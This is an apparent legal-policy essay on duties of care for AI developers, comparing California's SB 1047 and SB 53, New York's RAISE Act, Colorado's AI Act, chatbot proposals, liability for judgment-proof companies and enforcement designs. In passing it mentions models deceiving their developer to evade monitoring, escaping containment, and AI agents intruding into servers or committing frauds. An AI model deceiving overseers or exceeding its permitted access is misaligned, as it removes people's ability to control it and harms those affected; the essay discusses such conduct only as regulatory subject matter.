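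The limit to a "single incident" is there for a sensible reason: without it, the floor would depend more on a product's popularity than on its danger, and any very popular product might eventually count as catastrophic. For example, a chatbot with a billion users that contributes to one serious injury a year for every ten million users contributes to 100 serious injuries a year.

SB 1047 allowed some harms to be added together, since it covered damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. A drafter could extend that approach to other causes by adding together incidents that arise from the same defect within, say, 90 days. The 200,000 frauds would then qualify if they happened within that period, but unrelated injuries spread over several years would not.

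A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being the only cause, or even the main one, but trivial help is not enough. A chatbot that works out how to stabilise a terrorist's explosive has made a material contribution to the bomb, even if the terrorist does everything else, but one that only corrects the spelling in the ransom note has not. Many cases will be harder to judge. For example, a model might raise a team of trained chemists' chance of success from 60% to 80%, but nobody will be able to prove either figure.

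According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the test in an early version of SB 1047 was instead whether the harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. This focuses on what the model added, but it makes the developer's duty depend on the attacker's skill, because the same answer might make an attack much easier for a novice and only slightly easier for an expert. The final bill used "caused or materially enabled", which is closer to SB 53.

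The bills also exclude harm from information that people can get elsewhere, but SB 53's exclusion is narrower. SB 1047 excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model. SB 53 excludes information only if it is available "in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. Suppose a model combines fragments from forty scientific papers into a usable protocol for making a toxin. The developer could have argued under SB 1047 that every fragment was already public, but that argument should fail under SB 53 because nobody had published the protocol. SB 53 also prevents a developer from claiming the exclusion on the grounds that a smaller company's chatbot gives the same answer.

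New York's 2025 version further limited developers' responsibility for what other people do with a model. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and preventable result. That would have put much of the common law's argument over causation into the definition of harm. In a duty of care, it is simpler to ask those questions once, when deciding whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

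### The case for a narrow duty

A narrow duty gives developers clearer notice of what they must prevent. A company that has to prevent four kinds of disaster can assign a team to each, whereas one that has to prevent every foreseeable harm must consider things such as bad medical advice, insults, fraud and lost jobs. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for making its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions depend on "severe risk" without defining the term. A list of causes with a numerical floor avoids that mistake. It could still leave developers unsure how close their model comes to causing a listed disaster because, as the institute also points out, experts have no agreed method for measuring even the best-known dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

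A narrow duty also affects less speech. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help in releasing nerve gas, but millions discuss depression, sex or violence with chatbots for ordinary reasons. A developer liable for every conversation that distresses someone might block those subjects entirely. Child-safety duties face the same civil-liberties objection.

The best argument for concentrating on catastrophes is that compensation works tolerably well for many small harms, such as the loss of the pensioner's savings, but hardly at all for the largest ones. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its framework to harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The company would have to comply with such a law, so it has an interest in keeping the list of harms short, but its reasoning is sound.

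### The case for a broader duty

Most people harmed by AI models today suffer harms far below any of these thresholds. The *Garcia* case, for example, centred on a single death. A duty limited to catastrophes would not have helped that family, or a shop owner whose accounts an AI agent had emptied. Ordinary negligence law might not help them either.

Compensation can also fail for harms well below the floor. Character.AI, the company that Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring many of its staff. After a bankruptcy, people with unpaid claims usually compete for whatever money remains, while the product may continue under another company's name. The narrow duty's supporters are right that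 damages cannot repair a catastrophe, but a small company may also be unable to pay damages for a few deaths.

A broader duty might also help prevent catastrophes, because small accidents, like Weil's "warning shots", can expose the failings that cause large ones. A developer that can't keep an agent out of a competitor's server might not be able to keep it out of a hospital's either. SB 53 partly reflects this idea by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures a single person. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

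The argument is weaker for other harms. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it, that is some evidence of how the company balances safety against engagement, but very little evidence of whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. A duty to prevent emotional dependence therefore has to be justified by the harm dependence does, not by its usefulness for detecting biological risks.

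### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in an important decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. The Act set no minimum amount of harm, so unlawful discrimination against a single job applicant fell within the duty. But the duty did not extend to other kinds of harm, such as physical injury or theft.

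The act also placed a duty of reasonable care on businesses that used the systems. It presumed that developers and these businesses had taken reasonable care if they met its specific requirements, such as those on documentation and risk assessment. The attorney general could try to rebut the presumption, so compliance was not a complete defence.

Colorado's duty never came into force. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower law based on notice and disclosure, due to take effect in January 2027. The duty's failure suggests that such a duty is hard to sustain politically when it falls on employers, lenders and landlords as well as on the companies that build the technology. It does not show that judges would have found reasonable care unworkable, because no court applied the duty. A frontier duty would bind only a few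 developers, though they are much richer and better organised than most of the businesses Colorado tried to regulate.

### Proposals for a chatbot duty of care

A duty can also be limited by whom it protects. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, a Tech Policy Press article, Nonnecke (2026) proposes that companies with many minors among their users should have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to those minors. Nonnecke is a senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published a more detailed proposal four months later, so the two articles represent one organisation's position.

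Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the duty to cover a chatbot's design, development and operation, and to apply to companies that deploy chatbots as well as those that develop them. Companies would have to test their products for dangers to minors and publish the results as evidence of reasonable care. The dangers include sexual conversations, encouragement of self-harm and emotional dependence. The organisation links many of them to particular features, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its human-like personality. This makes the duty easier to apply, because a court can consider whether the company should have turned off a feature for children and doesn't have to review every sentence the chatbot produced.

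Americans for Responsible Innovation cites tests of ChatGPT for Teens by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The organisation argues that compulsory testing would probably have caught this before release, which is plausible because an outside group with less access found it. But testing would help only if the law also made the company fix the problems that testing revealed, which is the purpose of the duty of care.

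Nonnecke answers two common objections, one of which is that the duty would stifle innovation. Nonnecke replies that American car and toy makers still thrive after decades of safety regulation. But regulators control cars and toys largely through specific standards, on matters such as brakes and small parts, and not through a general duty alone. The comparison therefore supports safety law for chatbots, though it supports detailed rules at least as much as a duty of care.

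The other objection is that small companies could not cope. Nonnecke replies that courts judge what is reasonable in the circumstances and would be unlikely to expect as much from a start-up as from a large company. This is partly right, because a small company with few users creates less total risk, so an expensive precaution is harder to justify. But negligence law does not usually excuse a company from taking an obvious, affordable precaution just because the company is small, and it should not do so when the users are children.

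These chatbot proposals do not fit easily into a frontier bill. A companion chatbot can harm a child even if its model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a duty limited to frontier developers would miss many of the companies the proposals are meant to reach. A legislature that wants both a frontier duty and a chatbot duty should define separately which companies each one covers.

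### The cliff at the floor

If a statute sets a floor of more than 50 casualties, a developer owes the statutory duty when its carelessness could injure 51 people but not when it could injure 49. Suppose each serious injury costs $2 million and a safeguard would reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The Hand formula justifies spending up to $980,000 on the safeguard if the accident would injure 49 people and up to $1.02 million if it would injure 51. The statute would require nothing in the first case and up to $1.02 million of precautions in the second. Common-law negligence may cover the smaller accident, but only if a court finds that the developer owed the 49 people a duty.

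How sharply liability changes at a harm threshold depends on whether the threshold applies to the harm that happens or to the risk the developer took. If a statute imposes liability only for catastrophes that have occurred, the number of victims decides the case, and a fast emergency response could spare the developer liability by keeping that number below the threshold. SB 1047's duty instead concerned the risk of critical harm, so it would have excluded only conduct that could never have harmed enough people. If terrorists had used a model to poison a reservoir and engineers had shut off the supply after 49 people fell ill, the attorney general could still have argued that the developer had carelessly created a risk to thousands.

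A tiered duty would remove much of the remaining difficulty. The lower tier would require every developer subject to the duty to take reasonable care against death, physical injury and property damage, however few people were at risk. For developers whose models posed a catastrophic risk, an upper tier would add measures such as safety protocols, outside audits and penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. The table shows which events each design would cover. "Covered" means that the duty applies, not that the developer has breached it.

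| Event | Liability only for catastrophes that occur | Duty to avoid catastrophic risk | Tiered duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoning injures 49 people but could have killed thousands | Outside | Covered | Covered, upper tier |
| A factory agent's error injures 49 people, the most it could have harmed | Outside | Outside | Covered, lower tier |
| An agent commits 200,000 separate frauds, costing $2 billion | Outside, if the law requires a single incident | Outside, if the law requires a single incident | Covered, lower tier, if property includes money |
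| A chatbot leads one teenager to self-harm | Outside | Outside | Covered, lower tier |

Lawmakers already vary reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for lesser harms. California's usual deadline is 15 days, shortened to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A statute can therefore attach different obligations to different harms, but a late report is much easier to identify than a lack of reasonable care.

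The upper tier would still need a threshold, and developers would argue that their models fell just below it. Winning that argument would gain them less, because the lower tier would still require precautions in proportion to the risk. The legislature endorsed this principle in SB 53 when it called for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

The main drawback of a tiered duty is that the lower tier would lead to many more disputes, some of them over chatbot conversations. Limiting that tier to physical injury and property damage would exclude claims for distress alone, but not a claim that a chatbot's words led to a suicide. The drafter could reduce the burden by leaving ordinary injuries to lawsuits after the event and using official inspections and penalties before harm occurs only for catastrophic risks. The lower tier should also expressly cover the cost of investigating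 and repairing an AI agent's intrusion into a computer system, which negligence law generally does not compensate.

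## Penalising unreasonable risk before harm occurs

A developer that skips an obvious precaution owes nothing under negligence law if nobody suffers damage. The risk of a lawsuit with each release can still keep a developer careful if it could pay for any accident it caused, but this threat is much weaker when the possible loss exceeds everything the developer owns.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

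A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the people who cause harm own less than the harm would cost.

Suppose a developer worth $4 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The company could halve that chance by spending $100 million, which would reduce the expected harm from $500 million to $250 million. Because this reduction is larger than the cost of the precaution, omitting the precaution would be negligent under the Hand formula. But victims could collect at most $4 billion from the company, so its expected damages without the precaution are at most $40 million (1% of $4 billion). The company would therefore expect to save at least $60 million by not taking the precaution.

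Strict liability would give this company even less reason to be careful. Under negligence law, taking the precaution frees the company from all liability, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay if the remaining 0.5% risk led to harm. The table shows how much the precaution would save the company in expected damages. Bold figures exceed the precaution's $100 million cost, so the company would take it in those cases.

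| Company's assets | Saving under negligence | Saving under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| $15 billion | **$150 million** | $75 million |
| $50 billion | **$500 million** | **$250 million** |

A company needs assets of more than $10 billion before negligence law gives it a financial reason to take this precaution, and about $20 billion before strict liability does. A duty of care works better on this narrow point, provided a court would recognise skipping the precaution as careless.

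Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and their employees' consciences. The largest developers are also worth far more than $4 billion. But if every figure in the example were 100 times larger, the company would still skip the precaution, and a severe epidemic could do harm on that scale.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. An insurer that covered the full $50 billion would need to charge about $500 million for the careless release and $250 million for the careful one, so the company would save $250 million on its premium by spending $100 million on care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to compel the purchase because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay. It also cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem,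 and others in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. Shavell (2005) also considers minimum asset requirements, which would bar a company from the activity unless it could pay for a large part of the harm.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance for frontier developers, modelled on that of the nuclear power industry. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses. But the cover would have to be very large. In one example, a policy would have to pay out more than $20 billion before a precaution saved the developer more in premiums than it cost. Insurers would also have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, with no history of catastrophes to learn from. Trout does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

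### Bans, fines and court orders

A statute can instead make it unlawful to take an unreasonable risk, even if no harm results. The simplest form is a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The sanction for breaking the ban determines whether a company without the assets to pay a court judgment has any reason to obey it.

A fine has to outweigh what the company saves by being careless. In the example, the company saves $60 million, so a fine slightly above that would be enough if officials caught every violation. If they caught one in three, the fine would have to exceed $180 million. A legislature that chooses a round number without this kind of calculation may set a fine that companies would rather pay than take more care.

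An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge could forbid the company to release the model until it had taken the precaution, and the company would lose revenue every day it delayed. This works even if the company could never pay for the catastrophe, so it is the best of these remedies for the judgment-proof problem. But the attorney general has to learn of the danger in time. After release, a court can order the company to take the model off its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

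An emergency order is faster, because an official can issue it first and defend it in court afterwards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised such powers in their November 2026 outline. These powers would be useful when a company is about to publish dangerous weights. They would also let an official stop a model for political reasons, so the statute should require evidence of a specific danger and a court hearing within days.

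### How SB 1047 retreated

The 3 July 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let the attorney general seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if nobody had been harmed. A company might have been fined for an inadequate testing plan, for example. But a judge could have issued an injunction ordering a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The bill would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance and describe the kinds of AI event that might justify a state of emergency.

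In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to give up most of the power to penalise unreasonable risk before harm occurs. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, and applying it to a product for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, could easily be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes, and that companies would then have to follow mistaken requirements.

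Anthropic wanted the state to act before a catastrophe in only three situations:

- a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol;
- it made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Each developer would decide what its protocol contained. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

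Anthropic accepted that developers owe a duty of care, but disagreed about when the state could enforce it. It pointed out that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to help. It argued that developers should therefore investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them.

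The argument is good against detailed official standards in a young field, but weaker against penalties for plainly unreasonable conduct, which don't require officials to choose a company's methods. Anthropic also thought its approach should appeal to sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But a company worth $4 billion can lose at most $4 billion, so the public would bear the other $46 billion of the harm in the example.

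Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of Anthropic's proposals in August. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and, as Calvin explains, limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The limit on fines went further in one respect than Anthropic had asked, because Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that published no protocol or lied about one, even if no danger followed. Under the final text, the attorney general could seek an injunction against that company but not a fine.

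The amendments did the opposite for injunctions. The final text from the California Legislature no longer required harm or imminent risk for an injunction, but also dropped the references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin notes that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and calls that bar "high but reachable". A model that could help terrorists start an epidemic would probably meet it, if the attorney general could prove the danger.

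Some supporters of regulation thought the bill had lost its purpose. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, complained that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm, and compared this to holding an oil company to account only after a spill. The comparison is a fair criticism of relying on damages, but it misdescribes the bill, under which the attorney general could still have sought a fine for an imminent threat and an injunction even earlier. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but warned that the power to seek injunctions before any harm was "still a vector for overreach".

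#### What the fines would have cost

SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation at 30%. For a $200 million training run, those caps would be $20 million and $60 million.

Neither figure would have been enough to deter the $4 billion company. It saves $60 million by skipping the precaution, so the first fine would take away a third of that saving and a later one would only cancel it, even if officials caught every violation. The attorney general could have sought a larger total by treating one careless release as several violations, but the bill did not specify how to count them. A drafter should specify this, since it can change the total more than the percentage does.

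One advantage of linking the fine to the cost of computing was that larger models carried larger potential fines. The developer of a model with a $1 billion training run could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation. But a model that is cheap to train can be as dangerous as an expensive one. A better formula might also include the company's revenue or the amount it saved by omitting the precaution.

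The condition for a fine was ambiguous. The violation had to cause harm or constitute "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". If "imminent" applies only to "risk", a threat that might take a year to develop would meet the condition. If it also applies to "threat", the clause would not cover slowly prepared attacks, a gap also found in Anthropic's 2026 draft. The wording should make clear whether "imminent" applies to both.

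### New York's deleted ban

The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) compared it with frontier bills in California and Michigan and found that only New York's bill restricted deployment.

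The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, because the act defined "deploy" to include such use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company that never released a dangerous model could still have broken the law by using it internally. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. The attorney general could seek an injunction for any breach of these duties, and a fine of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation. The attorney general did not have to show that anyone had been harmed or that the danger was imminent, so New York had kept the broad power to fine that California gave up in August 2024.

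Governor Hochul then proposed replacing almost the whole act with the wording of SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators at first would not accept such a weakening. They eventually secured a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers, but lost the ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the original text in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect 90 days after enactment, which AGORA dates to 19 December, so the ban seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

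The amending bill from the New York State Legislature replaces the original article with one that omits both the ban and the duty to install appropriate safeguards. "Deploy" now means making a model available to someone else, though large developers must still send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer whose tests reveal a serious danger can release the model without breaching the act, as long as it reports the results accurately and its own framework allows the release.

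The act still bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership, offices and contacts, but it does not bar deployment at unreasonable risk. Assembly Member Alex Bores, a sponsor, told City & State that the deal had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". His description fits the reporting deadline, but New York ended up with California's position on the decision to release a model.

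The amendments also cut the fines by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that this brings them closer to California's, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The table compares the maximum fines for the developer of a model trained with $200 million of compute.

| Text | First violation | Later violation | What the attorney general must prove |
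|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | $20 million | $60 million | Any violation |
| SB 1047 as passed | $20 million | $60 million | A violation that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | Any breach of the developer's duties, including the ban |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | A missing or misleading document, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework |

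A $1 million fine is 0.5% of the cost of the training run. It might persuade a company to file a report on time, which costs little, but it would not persuade one to spend $100 million on a precaution. The new article also does not expressly allow the attorney general to seek an injunction, although New York's general law on persistent illegality in business might.

### Proving an unreasonable risk without an injury

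In an ordinary negligence case, the injury is evidence that the danger was real. An attorney general who sues before any harm occurs has to prove the danger with other evidence, mostly the developer's own records.

Suppose a developer's tests show that 40% of novices can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen with its model's help, compared with 10% without it. The developer's framework requires a filter on biological questions whenever a model raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. An employee warns in writing that the filter isn't ready. The developer releases the model without the filter because a competitor is about to launch.

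The test results are evidence of what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. They don't show how likely an attack is, but the attorney general may not need a precise probability. If the filter would have cost $5 million and an epidemic would do $10 billion of harm, the Hand formula requires the filter if it would have lowered the probability of an epidemic by more than one in 2,000. A court could find a reduction of that size likely without deciding whether the overall risk was 1% or 5%.

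An employee's warning shows that the company knew of the problem. Ignoring it isn't proof of carelessness, because large companies receive many warnings and some are mistaken. The company's response is more useful evidence. If managers repeated the tests and gave reasons for disagreeing, they may have acted reasonably. If they never replied, or asked the employee to stop putting such concerns in writing, a court could infer that they had chosen to take the risk. SB 1047 would have made such evidence easier to obtain by protecting employees who told the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk.

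A breach of the framework is the easiest of the three to prove. The company promised a filter for any model above 20 points and released a 30-point model without one. The amended RAISE Act makes this a violation without requiring proof that the release was unreasonable. But a company that set no limit could release the same model lawfully, so companies have a reason to promise less. The amended act also gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so a company might relax its limit, release the model and explain the change a month later.

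A statute can avoid this by treating a breach of the framework as evidence of unreasonable risk, but not as the only ground for a penalty. An attorney general could then also argue that the framework itself was inadequate. Anthropic warned in its August letter that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

Relying on test results gives companies a similar incentive not to test, because a company that never runs a test has no damaging result to hand over. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models before release and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Failure to test would itself have been a violation. Developers would have had to publish a redacted protocol before training, but they could have waited until 30 days after release to send the attorney general their statement about the model's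 dangers, when an injunction might be too late. A drafter who wants injunctions to prevent harm should require a summary of the test results some weeks before release, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

### Why uninjured people cannot sue for damages in federal court

The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a private plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Congress therefore could not penalise unreasonable risk before harm occurs simply by letting any member of the public sue a careless developer for damages.

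In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to 8,185 people whom a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and those people had standing to seek damages for its careless procedures. The other 6,332 did not, because their reports had stayed in the company's files. Congress had given consumers a right to sue, but the majority held that violating a statute is not itself a concrete injury and that a risk of future harm, on its own, does not support a claim for damages.

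A person unharmed by a reckless model release is in much the same position as those 6,332 class members. Under *TransUnion*, she might have standing to seek an injunction if the risk to her were sufficiently imminent and substantial. That would be hard to show for an attack that might never happen and could occur anywhere, at any time.

State courts are not bound by the federal limits on standing, so a state could allow uninjured people to sue there, though both versions of the RAISE Act ruled out private lawsuits. Public officials can enforce a statute without having suffered any injury, so a federal duty to avoid unreasonable risk would depend mainly on them for enforcement.

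Some near misses cause a concrete loss. A company that spends $300,000 investigating an AI agent's intrusion has lost money, even if the agent damaged nothing. The company would probably have standing in federal court, and a statute could let it recover damages that are generally unavailable under negligence law.

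## Choosing who enforces the duty

How well a duty of care protects people depends partly on who enforces it and when the enforcer learns of a breach. Suppose a developer plans to release a model next week without a filter that its own tests show is necessary. A regulator with inspectors in the building might already know. An attorney general would know only if an employee reported the plan. Anyone the model injured would find out after the injury, and a judge would find out when somebody brought a case.

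| Enforcer | What it knows | How fast it acts | Who pays | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist regulator | Technical detail, if it can hire experts and inspect companies | Within days, if it can issue orders itself | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Capture, political pressure |
| Attorney general | What employees, incident reports and subpoenas reveal | Days or weeks for an urgent injunction, years for a full case | Taxpayers, partly offset by fines | Inexperience, weak settlements |
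| Injured people | Their own injury, then whatever the court makes the developer disclose | Years, and usually only after harm | Usually their lawyers, for a share of the damages | Delay, secret settlements |
| Court acting on an agency's petition | What the agency and the developer present | Days for a temporary order, months for a final one | Taxpayers and the developer | Delay, inexperience |

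A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is high for frontier AI because the regulator would recruit from a handful of companies and lose staff to them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under it, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, would develop its evaluation methods with the firms it evaluates. Khan warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Public consultation and published reasons for each change would help, but OpenAI's proposal includes neither.

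An attorney general is harder to capture than a dedicated AI regulator, because frontier AI is a tiny part of the work of an office that also handles fraud, pollution and consumer complaints. For the same reason, the office may have nobody who can interpret a test of biological risk. It can hire experts for one case, but the developer will usually have better ones. An overstretched office may then settle for a payment and a promise to improve, so no court rules on what reasonable care required.

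Lawyers for injured people usually pay the costs of a case in return for a share of the damages, so they turn down small claims and those that are hard to prove. In a strong case, the developer can offer a large sum in exchange for silence. If the settlement keeps the evidence confidential, the next victim has to gather it again. A statute could let the parties keep the sum private but require them to give officials any safety evidence the lawsuit uncovered.

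### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability after an accident or regulation before it controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits by injured people are liability in this sense, but an attorney general who seeks an injunction before anyone is hurt is acting as a regulator would, through a court.

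Liability works better when companies know more than officials do, because each company can then choose the precautions that suit it. A frontier developer knows what a filter costs and how many honest users it turns away. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on this expertise by having companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. But the government knows some things that developers don't. Khan mentions classified intelligence and weapons expertise, which could show who is trying to build a pathogen and what help they still need. A regulator would also see how rival companies deal with the same danger. This factor therefore favours liability for frontier AI, but less strongly than for most industries.

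The second factor favours regulation because a catastrophe could leave a developer unable to pay the damages it owes. The third does too, because victims of an epidemic may never learn that a model helped the attacker, let alone which model. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, the developer will have no record of the conversation. Suppose a $10 million precaution would avert $30 million of expected harm, but only one such harm in four leads to a successful lawsuit. The developer then expects the precaution to save it $7.5 million in damages, so it has no financial reason to take it. The problem is smaller when an AI agent breaks into a company's database, since the company can often trace the intrusion.

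Liability normally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas regulators have to check careful companies as well as careless ones. This is a strong argument for liability when there are many people to check, such as drivers, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where Khan counts only about five labs. A regulator that cost $100 million a year would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points.

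For catastrophic harm, two factors strongly favour regulation and the other two weakly favour liability. The case for liability is stronger when an AI agent empties one pensioner's bank account, because the victim knows about the loss and the developer can afford to repay it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) found that using both methods is generally better, because neither alone generally reduces risk to the right level. Regulators lack knowledge, and companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A frontier AI statute could therefore give a regulator the power to act before a catastrophe and let injured people sue for any harm that still occurs.

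### Where the proposals put enforcement

Under SB 1047 as first proposed, the Frontier Model Division would have received developers' certifications and the attorney general would have sued. The August 2024 amendments removed the division from the bill. An existing state agency would instead have written the rules on thresholds and audits, with approval from a new nine-member board, but only the attorney general could have sued developers for breaching their safety duties. The amendments partly answered Anthropic's complaint that inexperienced officials would be telling developers how to prevent catastrophes. But they did not give the attorney general's office more expertise, and they removed a specialist body that could have helped it judge a developer's conduct.

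The AI LEAD Act leaves enforcement to victims and attorneys general, without a specialist regulator. That suits a bill about ordinary injuries.

The Senate negotiators of September 2026 favoured the commerce secretary to enforce the duty. Developers would have to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks", according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the statute used that wording, a developer with poor precautions might argue that its intentions were good, so the text would also need to require reasonable steps. The government could block a model before defending the decision in court. Senator Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests.

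### Anthropic's draft of October 2026

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court in Washington, D.C., and prove an imminent risk of catastrophic harm before it could block a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

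Courts reviewing an agency's decision often give some weight to its technical judgement. Under the draft, a judge with no training in biology would decide afresh whether a set of test results amounted to an imminent risk of an epidemic. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider it anyway, since the petition would be mainly about that harm, but a developer could argue that the omission was deliberate.

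The department would also depend on evaluators paid by developers. Stanciuc reports that evaluators would register with the department and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Their pay could not depend on the result of the evaluation, but an evaluator who reported a danger might still lose next year's contract. Evaluators would not need a licence, because they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

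The draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, and Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. The department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objects that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

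These criticisms are persuasive, especially the one about evaluators. The terms are worse together than any one is alone, because the department would have to convince a sceptical judge with evidence mostly from people the developer had chosen.

### The case for involving a judge

Anthropic had reason to fear a commerce secretary with unchecked power. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain government approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws. Anthropic suspended access for everyone in response. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology but argued that the security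 concern was vague and rested on a misunderstanding.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public knew few of the facts and that the officials involved faced few effective constraints. The Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, argued that the order created a de facto licensing system and that Congress urgently needed to replace it with legislation.

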